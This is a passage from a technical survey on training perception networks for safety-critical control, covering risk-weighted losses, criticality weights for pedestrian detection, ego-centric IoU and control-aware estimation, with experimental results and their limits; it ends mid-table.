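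The opposite mistake is to penalize harm too lightly. Suppose a completed trip is worth 1, a crash −100 and staying parked 0. A car that crashes once per 100 completed trips then scores the same as a parked car. If each trip is 10 km long, driving scores higher than parking once the car averages more than about 1,000 km per crash. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to nine published reward functions, one of them for a racing game. Seven gave a drive that crashed halfway a higher score than staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would score driving above parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

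The test takes a few minutes and works for any task cost. A designer who wants at most one crash per million kilometres, with 10 km trips, must set the crash penalty to the value of roughly 100,000 trips. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty can teach a learner that drives badly not to move. They suggest starting from a competent policy or raising the penalty gradually to its true value.

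Corso and colleagues leave false alarms out of their risk score, arguing that they affect efficiency, not collisions. A detector could therefore get a low risk score by reporting an aircraft in every frame. Only the standard part of their loss discourages false alarms, so λ, the weight of the risk term, determines how heavily the loss penalizes missed aircraft relative to false alarms.

### Perception errors as actions

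To find what a single error adds to the cost, Corso and colleagues use a Markov decision process. In such a process an agent in state s takes an action, incurs a cost, and moves to a random next state that depends only on s and the action. Normally the controller is the agent. Here the controller becomes part of the environment, and the perception error takes the place of the action. An error model, π_e(ε | s), gives the probability of each error ε in each state. The controller acts on s + ε, so the next state has the probability

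T_π(s′ | s, ε) = T(s′ | s, g(s + ε))

This removes the images from the problem. For the pendulum, the error model is a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 radians for the angle and 0.5 radians per second for the angular velocity. For the aircraft, the only possible error is missing an intruder (ε = 1 for a miss, 0 for a detection). A small network, fitted to the results of a conventionally trained detector on 10,000 images, gives the probability of detection from the altitude difference and the time left.

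Let Z(s, ε) be the total future cost if the network makes error ε in state s and later errors follow the error model. Z is random, and distributional dynamic programming computes its distribution backwards from the end of the run. At the last step the cost is known. One step earlier, for each state and error, the algorithm works out the controller's action and the possible next states. It then mixes the cost distributions of those next states, weighted by the probabilities of the states and of the next errors, and moves back another step. Ordinary dynamic programming passes back only the mean, whereas this version passes back a histogram, with 50 cost levels in both experiments.

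The histogram is necessary because CVaR does not combine across steps the way an average does. Majumdar and Pavone describe a two-stage problem in which the CVaR of the final cost is acceptable in every state that can occur after the first stage, but unacceptable at the start. An algorithm that passed only CVaR values backward from each stage would get the starting value wrong.

In a simplified encounter, an intruder approaches head-on at the same altitude, and the detector checks for it every five seconds. Each check succeeds independently with probability 0.4. After the first detection, the aircraft climbs at 8 m/s, the rate in the aircraft experiment, until the two pass. A first detection 15 seconds before they pass gives a separation of 120 m and a cost of 30. A miss 10 seconds before they pass leaves one more chance to detect the intruder, so the expected cost is 0.4 × 110 + 0.6 × 150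 = 134.

| Seconds left | Cost if detected now | Expected cost if missed now | Difference | Difference using the worst 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 28 | 28 | 111 |
| 25 | 0 | 46 | 46 | 136 |
| 20 | 0 | 77 | 77 | 150 |
| 15 | 30 | 108 | 78 | 120 |
| 10 | 70 | 134 | 64 | 80 |
| 5 | 110 | 150 | 40 | 40 |
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

An early miss does little harm on average because there will be more chances to detect the hazard. The expected harm of a miss is greatest when there is just enough time left to get out of the way. With zero seconds left, the situation is most dangerous, but a detection can no longer change the outcome.

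The risk function is the CVaR of this future cost:

ρ(s, ε) = CVaR_α[ Z(s, ε) ]

Corso and colleagues chose CVaR over the expected cost because the error model is a guess about a network that does not exist yet. If the finished network makes more or worse mistakes than assumed, a pessimistic score provides some margin. In the table, pessimism matters most in the early rows, where a good outcome depends on later observations.

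### From risk score to loss and training data

With this ρ, the new loss is L(s, ŝ) + λρ(s, ŝ − s), where L is the standard loss. Training follows the gradient of this sum, so the added term affects training only through how the risk changes with the error. If every error in a state carries the same risk, the term has no effect there, however dangerous the state is.

Where the risk changes with the error, the extra term can bias even a network that could measure the angle exactly. If the standard loss is the squared error, ε², and the risk has slope k near ε = 0, the sum ε² + λkε is smallest at ε = −λk/2, so the network learns an estimate slightly to the safe side. For a pendulum that leans to one side, this could mean exaggerating the lean, which makes the controller push harder. Part of any gain may then come from correcting a controller that pushes too weakly, and retuning the controller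 should be tested as another way to achieve the same.

A detector needs an adjustment because it outputs a confidence p̂ and reports an aircraft only above a threshold. The risk jumps at the threshold and is flat elsewhere, which gives training nothing to follow. Corso and colleagues interpolate instead:

ρ(s, p̂) = p̂ ρ(s, 0) + (1 − p̂) ρ(s, 1)

Raising the confidence from 0 to 1 now lowers the risk term by ρ(s, 1) − ρ(s, 0), the difference in the table. This difference acts as a criticality weight computed by simulating the loop, whereas many designers would set the weight by hand from distance or speed.

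The same risk function can guide the collection of training data. Each state gets the weight

w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

which is the risk of the worst possible error minus the risk of no error. They draw candidate states at random and keep each with a probability proportional to its weight. A pendulum that leans far over and is falling fast gets almost no weight, because its motor is too weak to save it whatever the network reports. Accurate estimates of such states would be wasted effort. The weight is high in a central band of states where the pendulum stays up with good estimates and falls with bad ones.

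Training on such a sample has much the same effect as multiplying the standard loss by w(s), but the sample also provides new images of the important states. A designer with only a fixed recording can only reweight the existing images.

### What the experiments found

For the pendulum, Corso and colleagues measured the mean time to failure over 100 runs of up to 500 steps, and repeated each training five times. With 10,000 noisy training images, the pendulum stayed up for 234 ± 62 steps (mean and standard error) under the standard loss and 492 ± 6 under the new loss. To test the sampling rule, they cut the training set to 50 examples. The pendulum then stayed up for 152 ± 89 steps with uniformly sampled data, and for the full 500 in every trial with risk-driven data.

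These are the best results among five values of α. With the new loss, even the worst value gave 391 ± 59 steps, far above the baseline. The evidence for the sampling rule is weaker. Its worst value gave 273 ± 65 steps, and the difference from the baseline is only slightly larger than the standard error of that difference. Performance declined when α was too high. Corso and colleagues think this is probably because assuming that the worst always happens makes failure seem inevitable in every state, so accuracy appears to be worth nothing.

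The aircraft experiment is closer to a real application. YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, was trained to find the intruder in 10,000 images rendered by a flight simulator. Once the detector had found the intruder, the aircraft obtained the remaining information, such as relative altitude, by interrogating the intruder. The test consisted of 1,000 simulated encounters in which the two aircraft flew nearly head-on in straight lines. Every encounter would end in a near collision without evasive action. Each version of the detector was trained three times.

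The new loss alone reduced near collisions only slightly. Risk-driven data with the standard loss reduced them by 33 percent, and combining that data with the new loss reduced them by 37 percent, so most of the gain came from the data. The additional reduction of about 4 percentage points from the new loss could be due to chance, since each version was trained three times.

The overall accuracy of the detectors hardly changed. On 1,000 test images with intruders at random positions, recall (the share of intruders found) was 0.38 for the baseline and 0.39 for the combined method, while precision (the share of detections that were correct) was 0.78 and 0.79. The combined method prevented more than a third of the near collisions while finding about as many aircraft as the baseline, which fits the claim that the location of errors matters more than their number. Since precision did not fall,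 the improvement probably did not come from just reporting more aircraft. But every encounter in the test called for a manoeuvre, so the experiment could not show whether needless manoeuvres became more frequent in ordinary traffic.

The loss doubled the pendulum's time to failure but barely helped the aircraft. One plausible reason is that the pendulum's errors have a direction, so the loss can push them to the safe side. A detector either detects the intruder or misses it, so the loss can only shift the emphasis of training, and choosing better images does that more effectively.

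### Limits of the method

The calculation needs a table over all states. The aircraft problem used 41 altitude differences, 21 vertical rates, 42 time steps and three previous actions, or about 108,000 combinations, and the calculation took less than ten seconds. Six variables with 41 values each would give nearly five billion combinations. Corso and colleagues suggest replacing the table with a learned approximation but did not try it.

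The error model is another weak point because it assumes that the probability of an error depends only on the current state. In the table above, after a miss at 30 seconds, the chance of missing all five remaining looks is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. If haze hides the intruder throughout the approach, that chance is close to 100 percent, and the expected cost of the first miss rises from 28 to 150. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) points out that danger may require many failures in a row, which makes the risk estimate especially sensitive to this assumption. Training also changes the detector's errors, which makes the error model less accurate, but a designer can refit the model and recompute the risk.

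For the same reason, the method does not cover systems that filter their estimates over time. Many trackers keep an aircraft in memory when the detector loses it for a frame, so a single miss may do no harm, and the risk function would overstate its danger.

A risk score is also valid for only one controller. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026), switching a driving system to a detector that uses more compute changed the safety loss of one published planner in some situations, and made it worse in 44 percent of those. For another planner, the same detections changed the safety loss in only 5 of 1,440 situations. A designer who replaces a controller should therefore recompute the risk function.

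The loss lowers risk on the training examples but guarantees nothing about the running system, as Corso and colleagues state. Applying a risk score at run time can give a guarantee. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a correction step takes all the states that could have produced the network's output, keeps those in the safe set, and passes the riskiest to the controller. For lane keeping, it assumes the car is as far from the lane centre as the output allows. The system provably stays in the safe set as long as the possible states always include the true one. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) uses a model of the perception errors to derive a condition under which the closed loop is stable on average. Barrier and Lyapunov terms are meant to provide guarantees through the loss itself.

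When scoring each error is impractical, designers can turn the safety requirement into a performance target for the whole network. In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) use a simulator to search for the levels of perception performance at which the complete system is safe enough. The designer then knows how good a detector must be, but not which of its errors to correct first.

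### Scoring outcomes against a set of rules

Instead of computing the risk in advance, a designer can run the loop during training and score what happens. A rulebook, a formalism from research on automated driving, does this with several rules, ranked by importance. Each rule assigns a run a violation score, with zero for full compliance. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, use such scores to fine-tune a camera-based object detector in CARLA, a driving simulator. They leave out the ranking and simply add the scores of four rules:

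- Collision: the square of the car's speed on impact, as a measure of severity.
- Clearance: the number of metres by which the gap to an object ahead falls short of a safe braking distance.
- Needless braking: the deceleration when the road ahead is clear.
- Progress: the shortfall in acceleration when the road ahead is clear.

The last two charge for needless caution, which the risk function for aircraft leaves out.

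Reinforcement learning suits this setting because it needs no derivative of the controller or simulator. The detector outputs probabilities for each object's type and the corners of its bounding box. During training, it samples a detection from these probabilities, the controller brakes or accelerates in response, and the simulator computes the consequences. The standard policy-gradient method then makes detections with good consequences more probable.

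Fan and colleagues modify this step. When a wrong box leads to a violation, they replace it with the correct box and use the violation score as the reward. In effect, this is supervised training on the correct boxes, with violation scores from the simulator as criticality weights. Training started from a detector that had already learned from ordinary photographs and took 100 simulated drives of ten seconds each.

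The comparison covered three rewards: one for accurate boxes, one based on the rules, and a mixture of the two. The test drives took place on a new map, in clear weather and in fog that the detector had not been fine-tuned on. Lower scores are better.

| Reward | Collision score, clear | Total score, clear | Collision score, fog | Total score, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 42.8 | 105.6 | 303.6 | 479.3 |
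| Rules only | 25.1 | 76.5 | 47.4 | 129.4 |
| Mixture | 45.7 | 102.3 | 86.1 | 164.0 |

The rules-only detector did best overall in both conditions. Its lower collision score did not come from needless braking, for which it scored zero in both. The rules had shifted accuracy to the objects on which the controller acted. In clear weather, the rules-only detector recognised 84 percent of the objects ahead in the vehicle's own lane, compared with 54 percent for the accuracy-only detector, but it recognised 58 percent of other objects, compared with 66 percent.

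The size of the effect is uncertain. Fan and colleagues give no error bars, and the mixture had slightly more severe collisions than the accuracy-only detector in clear weather. The total adds squared speeds to metres and accelerations, so changing the units would change the weight of each rule. Ranking the rules, as the original formalism does, would avoid that. The gap in fog is large partly because the accuracy-only detector recognised only 25 percent of the objects in its lane there.

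Evidence from whole driving models supports scoring what the car actually does. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), reinforcement learning cut the share of closed-loop runs in which the car left the road from 24 to 12 percent. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compares two rewards for fine-tuning the same planner, which originally succeeded in 82.2 percent of closed-loop tests. Fine-tuning with a reward for the planner's predicted path lowered the success rate to 78.1 percent, while a reward for the motion that resulted from executing the plan raised it to 95.2 percent.

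## Weighting errors by how dangerous they are

Computing a risk score for every possible error takes a simulator and a model of the network's mistakes. A cheaper route keeps the standard loss and multiplies each example's share of it by a criticality weight:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the ordinary loss on example i, and wᵢ is large where a mistake would be dangerous. The designer can often compute the weights from recorded data and leave the rest of the training code almost unchanged. The published designs differ mainly in where the weight comes from.

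### Weights from distance and time to collision

Many object detectors train with the focal loss, a version of cross-entropy for images in which background patches vastly outnumber objects. If a pedestrian is present and the network gives this a probability p, the loss is

FL = −α(1 − p)^γ log p

The factor (1 − p)^γ reduces the loss on pedestrians the network already recognises confidently, so training focuses on the hard ones. Common settings are γ = 2 and α = 0.25.

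Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, change the exponent from γ to γ − κ, where κ runs from 0 for a pedestrian in no danger to 1 for one in the greatest danger. It combines a collision term and a distance term:

κ = (2κ_c + κ_d)/3, with κ_c = 1 − (TTC/TTC_max)² and κ_d = 1 − (d/d_max)²

Each term is zero beyond its maximum. The distance to the pedestrian is d, and TTC is a worst-case time to collision. They compute every position the pedestrian could reach within a given time and every position the car could reach along its lane in that time. TTC is the first moment when the two regions overlap, even if a collision is unlikely. A slow car can't reach much of its lane quickly, so TTC can be long even when a pedestrian is directly in front of it. They added the distance term to cover that case.

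Suppose d_max is 40 m, TTC_max is 4 seconds, and a pedestrian is 20 m away with a worst-case time to collision of 1 second. Then κ_c is 0.94, κ_d is 0.75 and κ is 0.875, so the exponent falls from 2 to 1.125.

| Probability the network gives the pedestrian | Focal loss | Safety-adapted loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.466 | 0.511 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.082 | 0.129 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.0080 | 0.0230 | 2.9 |
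| 0.9 | 0.0003 | 0.0020 | 7.5 |

The extra weight goes mostly to pedestrians the network already recognises. For a pedestrian it has almost entirely missed, the loss rises by only 10 percent, and its slope with respect to the network's raw score falls by 7 percent. The new exponent therefore helps endangered pedestrians keep their influence on training once the network partly detects them, but it does little extra to correct outright misses. A plain multiplier such as 1 + κ would raise the loss by the same factor at every probability.

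Lyssenko and colleagues tested the loss with two widely used detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. They call a pedestrian critical if the pedestrian is less than 20 m away and the worst-case time to collision is under 1.7 seconds, roughly the time a car needs to brake from an urban speed of 13 m/s. They also tried γ = 1 for all pedestrians to check whether a lower exponent would help without any measure of danger.

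| Detector and loss | Recall, critical | Recall, others within 20 m | Recall, the rest | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, γ = 2 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.441 | 0.782 |
| RetinaNet, γ = 1 | 0.899 | 0.775 | 0.411 | 0.830 |
| RetinaNet, γ − κ | 0.906 | 0.803 | 0.433 | 0.778 |
| FCOS, γ = 2 | 0.918 | 0.879 | 0.649 | 0.316 |
| FCOS, γ = 1 | 0.830 | 0.796 | 0.535 | 0.320 |
| FCOS, γ − κ | 0.950 | 0.878 | 0.644 | 0.322 |

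The safety-adapted loss gave the best recall for critical pedestrians with both detectors, and overall precision barely changed. But the validation set has only 159 critical pedestrians. RetinaNet found about 144 of them instead of 140, and FCOS about 151 instead of 146. Lyssenko and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so gains of four and five pedestrians are weak evidence. With FCOS, recall for critical pedestrians rose at every level of visibility, not only for those in plain view.

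The weight may not need to include time to collision. A weight that used distance alone matched the combined weight's recall for critical pedestrians, at 0.950 with FCOS and 0.906 with RetinaNet. Its precision was lower, at 0.291 instead of 0.322 with FCOS and 0.721 instead of 0.778 with RetinaNet.

All of these figures measure detection. No controller acted on the outputs, so we don't know whether a car would have hit fewer people. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, point out that research on critical objects rarely shows any benefit for driving. They fed detections from ten nuScenes drives to a path planner and measured how far its plans departed from those it made with the true objects. They then kept every detection that would be highly critical if real, even when the detector had little confidence in it. In one scene this recovered a bus that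 the usual confidence threshold had removed, but the overall median departure rose from 22.7 to 27.3 because the planner also swerved or braked for many objects that did not exist. They applied this rule at run time, not in training, but a loss that pushes a detector to report more pedestrians near the car could have the same side effect.

### Weights within an object

A detector must also locate what it finds, usually by drawing a box around it. The standard measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted box P shares with the true box G, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A box slightly too near and a box slightly too far can have the same IoU.

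Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, proposed that the predicted box should cover the whole object as seen from the car and never lie farther away than the object. A detector could meet this requirement by placing every box directly in front of the car, so their loss also kept terms for accuracy.

Two years later, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, built the preference into the overlap itself. Ego-centric IoU gives each point (x, y) of the true object the weight

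ω(x, y) = [ρ_G / ρ(x, y)]^α

where ρ(x, y) is the distance from the car to that point, ρ_G is the distance to the object's centre, and α sets the strength of the effect. With A for ordinary area and A_ω for area weighted by ω,

EC-IoU = A_ω(P ∩ G) / [A_ω(G) + A(P) − A(P ∩ G)]

The loss is 1 − EC-IoU. The last two terms of the denominator penalize any part of the predicted box that lies outside the object, so an oversized box scores badly.

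For a car 4 m long and 2 m wide that points straight ahead with its centre 10 m away, α = 4 gives points at the near end a weight of about 2.4 and points at the far end about 0.5. A predicted box of the right size has an ordinary IoU of 0.60 whether it is 1 m too near or 1 m too far. Its EC-IoU is about 0.72 if it is too near and 0.47 if it is too far, so placing it too far away gives almost twice the loss.

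The exact box still has the highest score, 1, so a network that can locate an object exactly gains nothing by drawing it closer. An uncertain network scores best with a box shifted towards the car. The effect fades with distance. At 50 m, the weights at the two ends of the same car are about 1.2 and 0.9. EC-IoU also does not favour one object over another, because every object has a weight of 1 at its centre. A designer who wants nearby pedestrians to count more than parked cars needs a separate weight for each object.

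Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, tested the loss on two camera-based detectors, PGD and PETR, training each three times. With α = 4, average precision for PGD rose from 46.9 to 47.6 percent. The nuScenes detection score, which also counts errors in position, size, heading and speed, rose from 52.1 to 52.5 for PETR. So emphasizing the near side of objects did not reduce general accuracy in these detectors.

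They then added the loss to SparseDrive, a planner that detects objects in camera images and outputs a path for the car. They left the planning loss unchanged and trained each version ten times.

| Detection loss | Detection score | Distance from the human driver's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.43 | 0.59 m | 0.111% |
| With EC-IoU, α = 2 | 51.68 | 0.60 m | 0.086% |
| With EC-IoU, α = 4 | 51.46 | 0.60 m | 0.078% |

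The collision rate fell by 30 percent, while the general detection score fell by about one point. Part of the gain could come from adding any overlap term, because the original loss had none and Liao and colleagues did not train a version with ordinary IoU. The collision rate was lower at α = 4 than at α = 2, which gives some support to the ego-centric weighting, but they report only the averages of the ten trainings, not their spread.

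### What the SparseDrive collision rate measures

Liao and colleagues measured the lower collision rate, which they call an improvement in system-level safety, without driving a real or simulated car. They used the open-loop protocol from *SparseDrive* (2024), which lays the planned path over a recorded scene and checks whether the car's box would overlap another road user's box within the next three seconds. The other road users keep to their recorded paths regardless of the planned path.

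These rates also represent very few samples. The evaluation part of nuScenes has 6,019 samples, according to *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), so a rate of 0.111 percent is about 6.7 samples per trained network, and 0.078 percent is about 4.7. Repeating the training ten times makes these averages more stable, but every network was tested on the same few difficult scenes.

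The gain can be compared with results from the original SparseDrive experiments. The small version of the planner, whose detection score of 52.5 nearly equals the baseline's here, already had a published collision rate of 0.08 percent. After training, that planner lowers the score of any path that would hit another road user's predicted position, and this step alone had cut the collision rate from 0.12 to 0.08 percent.

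Collision rates on nuScenes may also depend little on perception. Li, Yu and colleagues found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) that 73.9 percent of the data is straight driving. When they gave another planner, VAD, blank camera images, it could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths were only slightly worse because it also received the car's own speed. A small network with no camera input matched the leading planners of the time on collision rate. A low collision rate on this data is therefore poor evidence of good perception, though these results do not show that SparseDrive ignores its cameras.

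SparseDrive does far worse when its plans control a simulated car. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) ran the unmodified planner 2,000 times in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds recorded streets as realistic images and puts other vehicles on a collision course. It crashed in 52.7 percent of runs. On the nuScenes recordings, its collision rate was between 0.01 and 0.23 percent, depending on how far ahead its plans were checked. The two rates are not directly comparable because the simulator contains only emergencies, but results on the recordings are clearly a poor guide to how the planner handles danger.

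Theocharous and colleagues then trained the planner on 100 artificial emergencies together with ordinary drives, and gave it extra evasive paths to choose from. The closed-loop collision rate fell to 28.2 percent. On the nuScenes recordings, however, the three-second collision rate rose from 0.23 to 0.34 percent, and the planned paths moved farther from the human driver's. A comparison on the recordings alone would therefore have favored the earlier version, which crashed almost twice as often in the simulator. Liao and colleagues did not run their retrained SparseDrive in a closed loop, so its effect on real or simulated crashes is unknown.

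### Weights from the controller's reaction

Weighting errors by distance or time to collision relies on a guess about what affects the controller's output. A designer who has the controller can instead run it on different inputs and see which ones change its output. McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022) did this in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* for a network that predicts where pedestrians will walk over the next three seconds.

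Let y be the paths that all the pedestrians really took, and g(y) the action that the controller would choose if it knew them. For each pedestrian n, the network being trained samples K possible paths. The controller then runs again with pedestrian n on sampled path k and everyone else on their true paths, which gives an action g(y with ŷₙᵏ). The weight is the largest change in the action:

wₙ = maxₖ | g(y) − g(y with ŷₙᵏ) |

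Training minimises the weighted negative log-likelihood, −Σₙ wₙ log q(yₙ | x), where x is the past movements and q is the network's predicted distribution. The method requires running the controller many times, but not differentiating it. A scene with 20 pedestrians and ten samples per pedestrian takes 201 runs.

Suppose the controller would accelerate at 1 m/s² if everyone stayed on the pavement. In one of ten sampled paths, a pedestrian ahead steps into the road, and the controller would brake at 4 m/s². The maximum-change weight for this pedestrian is 5, whereas averaging the change over the ten samples would give a weight of only 0.5. A pedestrian behind the car has a weight of zero with both methods, because none of their possible paths would change the controller's action.

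McAllister and colleagues tested the result in a closed loop, which the nuScenes studies did not do. A car in the CARLA simulator drove 200 m along a road with pedestrians on both pavements, some of whom crossed at right angles. The controller was designed to keep to the speed limit and to stop short of the nearest predicted collision. Pedestrians crossed more often in the test than in the training data. The researchers ran 100 episodes for each training objective, and each episode ended with success, a collision, or a time-out after 60 seconds.

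| Training objective | Collisions | Average speed | Displacement error | Control error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard likelihood | 11 | 9.97 m/s | 2.09 m | 0.59 |
| Maximum-change weight | 1 | 9.46 m/s | 2.14 m | 0.55 |
| Mean-change weight | 7 | 8.86 m/s | 2.29 m | 0.58 |
| Gradient weight, at the predicted path | 4 | 9.53 m/s | 1.98 m | 0.60 |
| Gradient weight, at the true path | 9 | 9.74 m/s | 2.00 m | 0.60 |
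| Control discrepancy as the loss | 14 | 10.45 m/s | 3.48 m | 0.63 |
| True distribution of paths, no training | 2 | 10.54 m/s | 1.58 m | 0.51 |

The displacement error is the average distance between predicted and true positions. The control error is the difference between the controller's action and the one it would have taken with the true paths. In the last row, samples from the simulator's own pedestrian model replace the network's predictions, as a reference for very good prediction.

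With the maximum-change weight, the car had one collision instead of 11, although the average displacement error was slightly larger than with standard training. It also drove 5 percent slower, which may explain some of the benefit but not all of it, since it was slowest with the mean-change weight and still had seven collisions. The maximum probably works better because crossings are rare, and averaging over samples reduces the influence of the one path that would have mattered.

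Gradient weights measure how much the action changes when a path shifts by a tiny amount. They require a differentiable controller, and they can miss the effects of larger shifts. If a pedestrian stands well back from the kerb, a shift of one centimetre doesn't change the action, but a decision to cross would change it a lot. The gradient weight at the predicted path still reduced collisions to four and gave the lowest displacement error of any trained network in the table. With counts this small, the difference between four collisions and one could be due to chance.

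Training on the control discrepancy, |g(y) − g(ŷ)|, with no likelihood term gave the worst result, although this objective sounds the most task-aware. It led to 14 collisions and, surprisingly, a larger control error than standard training. A likely reason is that many wrong paths produce the same action as the true one, so the loss is flat over large regions and gives the network no direction in which to improve. The displacement error of 3.48 m fits this explanation. A weighted likelihood, by contrast, still pulls every prediction towards the true path, and the weights change only the strength of the pull.

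McAllister and colleagues also tried weights that need no access to the controller. They trained a different kind of predictor that also learns to imitate the car's own driving, and weighted each pedestrian by how strongly the imitation relied on that pedestrian. Collisions fell only from 11 to 9, with an average speed of about 14 m/s in both cases.

These results cover one type of road, one danger and one simple controller, and McAllister and colleagues call for tests in other settings. Still, the drop from 11 collisions to one is the strongest closed-loop evidence among the three designs.

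### What a weight cannot express

A weight scales the loss without changing its shape. A squared distance error multiplied by 5 still penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so the network learns to be more accurate but not to favor underestimates. The controller-based weights have the same limitation. Failing to predict a crossing and predicting one that doesn't happen can change the braking by the same amount and so receive the same weight, although the first error may kill someone and the second only delays the journey.

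To account for the direction of an error, the designer has to change the shape of the loss. The pinball loss does this for a single quantity, and the risk function in Corso and colleagues' method does it for any state and error. EC-IoU accounts for direction with weights, but only because they vary across the object, so the loss penalizes missing the near end more than missing the far end.

Yes-or-no outputs are a partial exception, because a weight on the examples with a pedestrian shifts the balance between misses and false alarms. If the true probability of a pedestrian is p and these examples count w times as much in the cross-entropy, the best output is

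p̂ = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and w = 4, the output is 0.5. The detector reports pedestrians more readily, but its output is no longer a probability, and a planner that uses it as one will overestimate the danger. If the unweighted network already gives accurate probabilities, the designer could get the same detections by lowering the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. Designers should therefore compare any weighted detector with the standard one at the same rate of false alarms.

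This comparison is difficult near the car, where it matters most. A false alarm corresponds to no real pedestrian, so it has no true distance or time to collision. Lyssenko and colleagues could report precision only for the whole image set, and they leave the criticality of false alarms to future work. Their figures therefore do not show whether false alarms increased right in front of the car.

Weighting each object separately can also miss dangers that arise from several errors together. Suppose two pedestrians cross side by side. The method of McAllister and colleagues replaces one pedestrian's path at a time, so the controller still brakes for the other. Neither replacement changes the action much, so both pedestrians get a weight near zero, even though a network that missed both would cause a collision. Replacing the paths of neighbouring pedestrians as a group would correct this but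 would require more controller runs.

### How a weight starves other cases

Extra weight on some examples leaves a smaller share of the training signal for the rest. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the cost. The effective number of examples is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 examples are critical and the others have a weight of 1. If each critical example has a weight of 10, they make up 9 percent of the total weight, and the effective number of examples is about 6,000. With a weight of 100, they make up half of the total, and the effective number falls to about 390. The network may then memorise those 100 examples and learn little from the other 9,900.

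Milder weights can also make a detector miss more non-critical objects. In the nuScenes test, the safety-adapted loss lowered RetinaNet's recall for non-critical pedestrians from 0.441 to 0.433, or roughly 50 fewer people detected. That may be acceptable in return for detecting four more critical pedestrians and about 15 others nearby, but some of the distant pedestrians it misses will be close a few seconds later.

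A loss that does not weight objects relative to one another can make detection worse for a whole class. In the 2024 tests of EC-IoU, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned PGD on KITTI, another collection of recorded drives, with 28,742 cars and only 4,487 pedestrians. The safety-weighted detection score rose from 14.5 to 18.5 for cars but fell from 5.6 to 5.3 for pedestrians. Fine-tuning with ordinary IoU lowered the pedestrian score further, to 4.5, so the ego-centric weights probably did not cause the drop. More likely causes are the small number of pedestrians and their small size in the images. These figures are the best of ten runs. They suggest that a loss meant to improve safety needs to be checked on each class of road user.

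A weight may also emphasise the wrong moment. The collision term κ_c is largest as the time to collision approaches zero, when a detection comes too late to help, as in the aircraft example above. A weight that peaks shortly before the last chance to brake would fit the task better. The designer can find that point by simulating the controller with detections at different times.

A simple safeguard is to give every example a minimum weight, for instance w = 1 + λκ, and to raise λ in small steps while measuring recall separately for each class and distance. The controller-based weights lack such a minimum, so a pedestrian who does not affect the action contributes nothing to training. If the designer later changes the controller so that this pedestrian does affect the action, the network may never have learned to predict people in that position.

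## Training an estimator through a fixed controller

In the previous section, the designer computes a weight for each object and multiplies a standard loss by it. If the controller is differentiable, training can instead pass each estimate through the controller and penalize the resulting change in the action. Errors then count more in the parts of the state that the controller reacts to, and the designer does not have to write a formula for the weights. This approach, called control-aware estimation, suits networks that estimate the current state.

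### The action-consistency loss

The designer starts with a controller g that works well on the true state s, and freezes it. For each training example, the network turns the observation into an estimate ŝ. The controller then computes one action from the estimate and another from the true state, which usually comes from a simulator. The action-consistency loss is the mean squared difference between the two actions:

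L_a = E[ ‖g(ŝ) − g(s)‖² ]

Backpropagation carries the derivative of this loss through the controller to the network, and training changes only the network. The plant does not appear in the formula, so the method works on recorded data and does not need a differentiable simulator. The risk term of Corso and colleagues can bias a network that is able to measure the state exactly, but this loss does not, because an exact estimate always has a loss of zero.

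For small errors, the loss has a simple form. Let ε = ŝ − s, and let J be the controller's Jacobian, a matrix whose entries say how much each component of the action changes per unit change in each component of the state. Then g(ŝ) ≈ g(s) + Jε, and so

‖g(ŝ) − g(s)‖² ≈ (Jε)ᵀ(Jε) = εᵀJᵀJε

This is a squared estimation error with the weight matrix JᵀJ. Plain squared error uses the identity matrix instead. Shcherba and colleagues, who derive this result, point out that J depends on the state, so the weights do too. Errors in a direction that does not affect the action carry no first-order penalty. For a linear controller u = Ks, J equals K and the formula is exact for errors of any size.

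Fixed weights in the loss do not help a linear controller if the network already outputs the conditional mean. They can help only if the network falls short of the conditional mean or the controller is nonlinear.

Sensitivity can also guide a network's attention. *End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention* (2025) computes the derivative of the control output with respect to the visual features at each place on a bird's-eye map. It then trains an attention module to predict these derivatives, so that the network emphasises the places that affect the parking manoeuvre.

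### Two estimators for one controller

Suppose a controller with gain K = [3, 0.5] acts on estimates of position and speed, which have errors ε₁ and ε₂. The action error is 3ε₁ + 0.5ε₂. If ε₁ and ε₂ are independent, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the variance of the action error is 9σ₁² + 0.25σ₂².

| | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of position error | 0.2 | 0.1 |
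| Standard deviation of speed error | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Mean squared error | 0.08 | 0.1325 |
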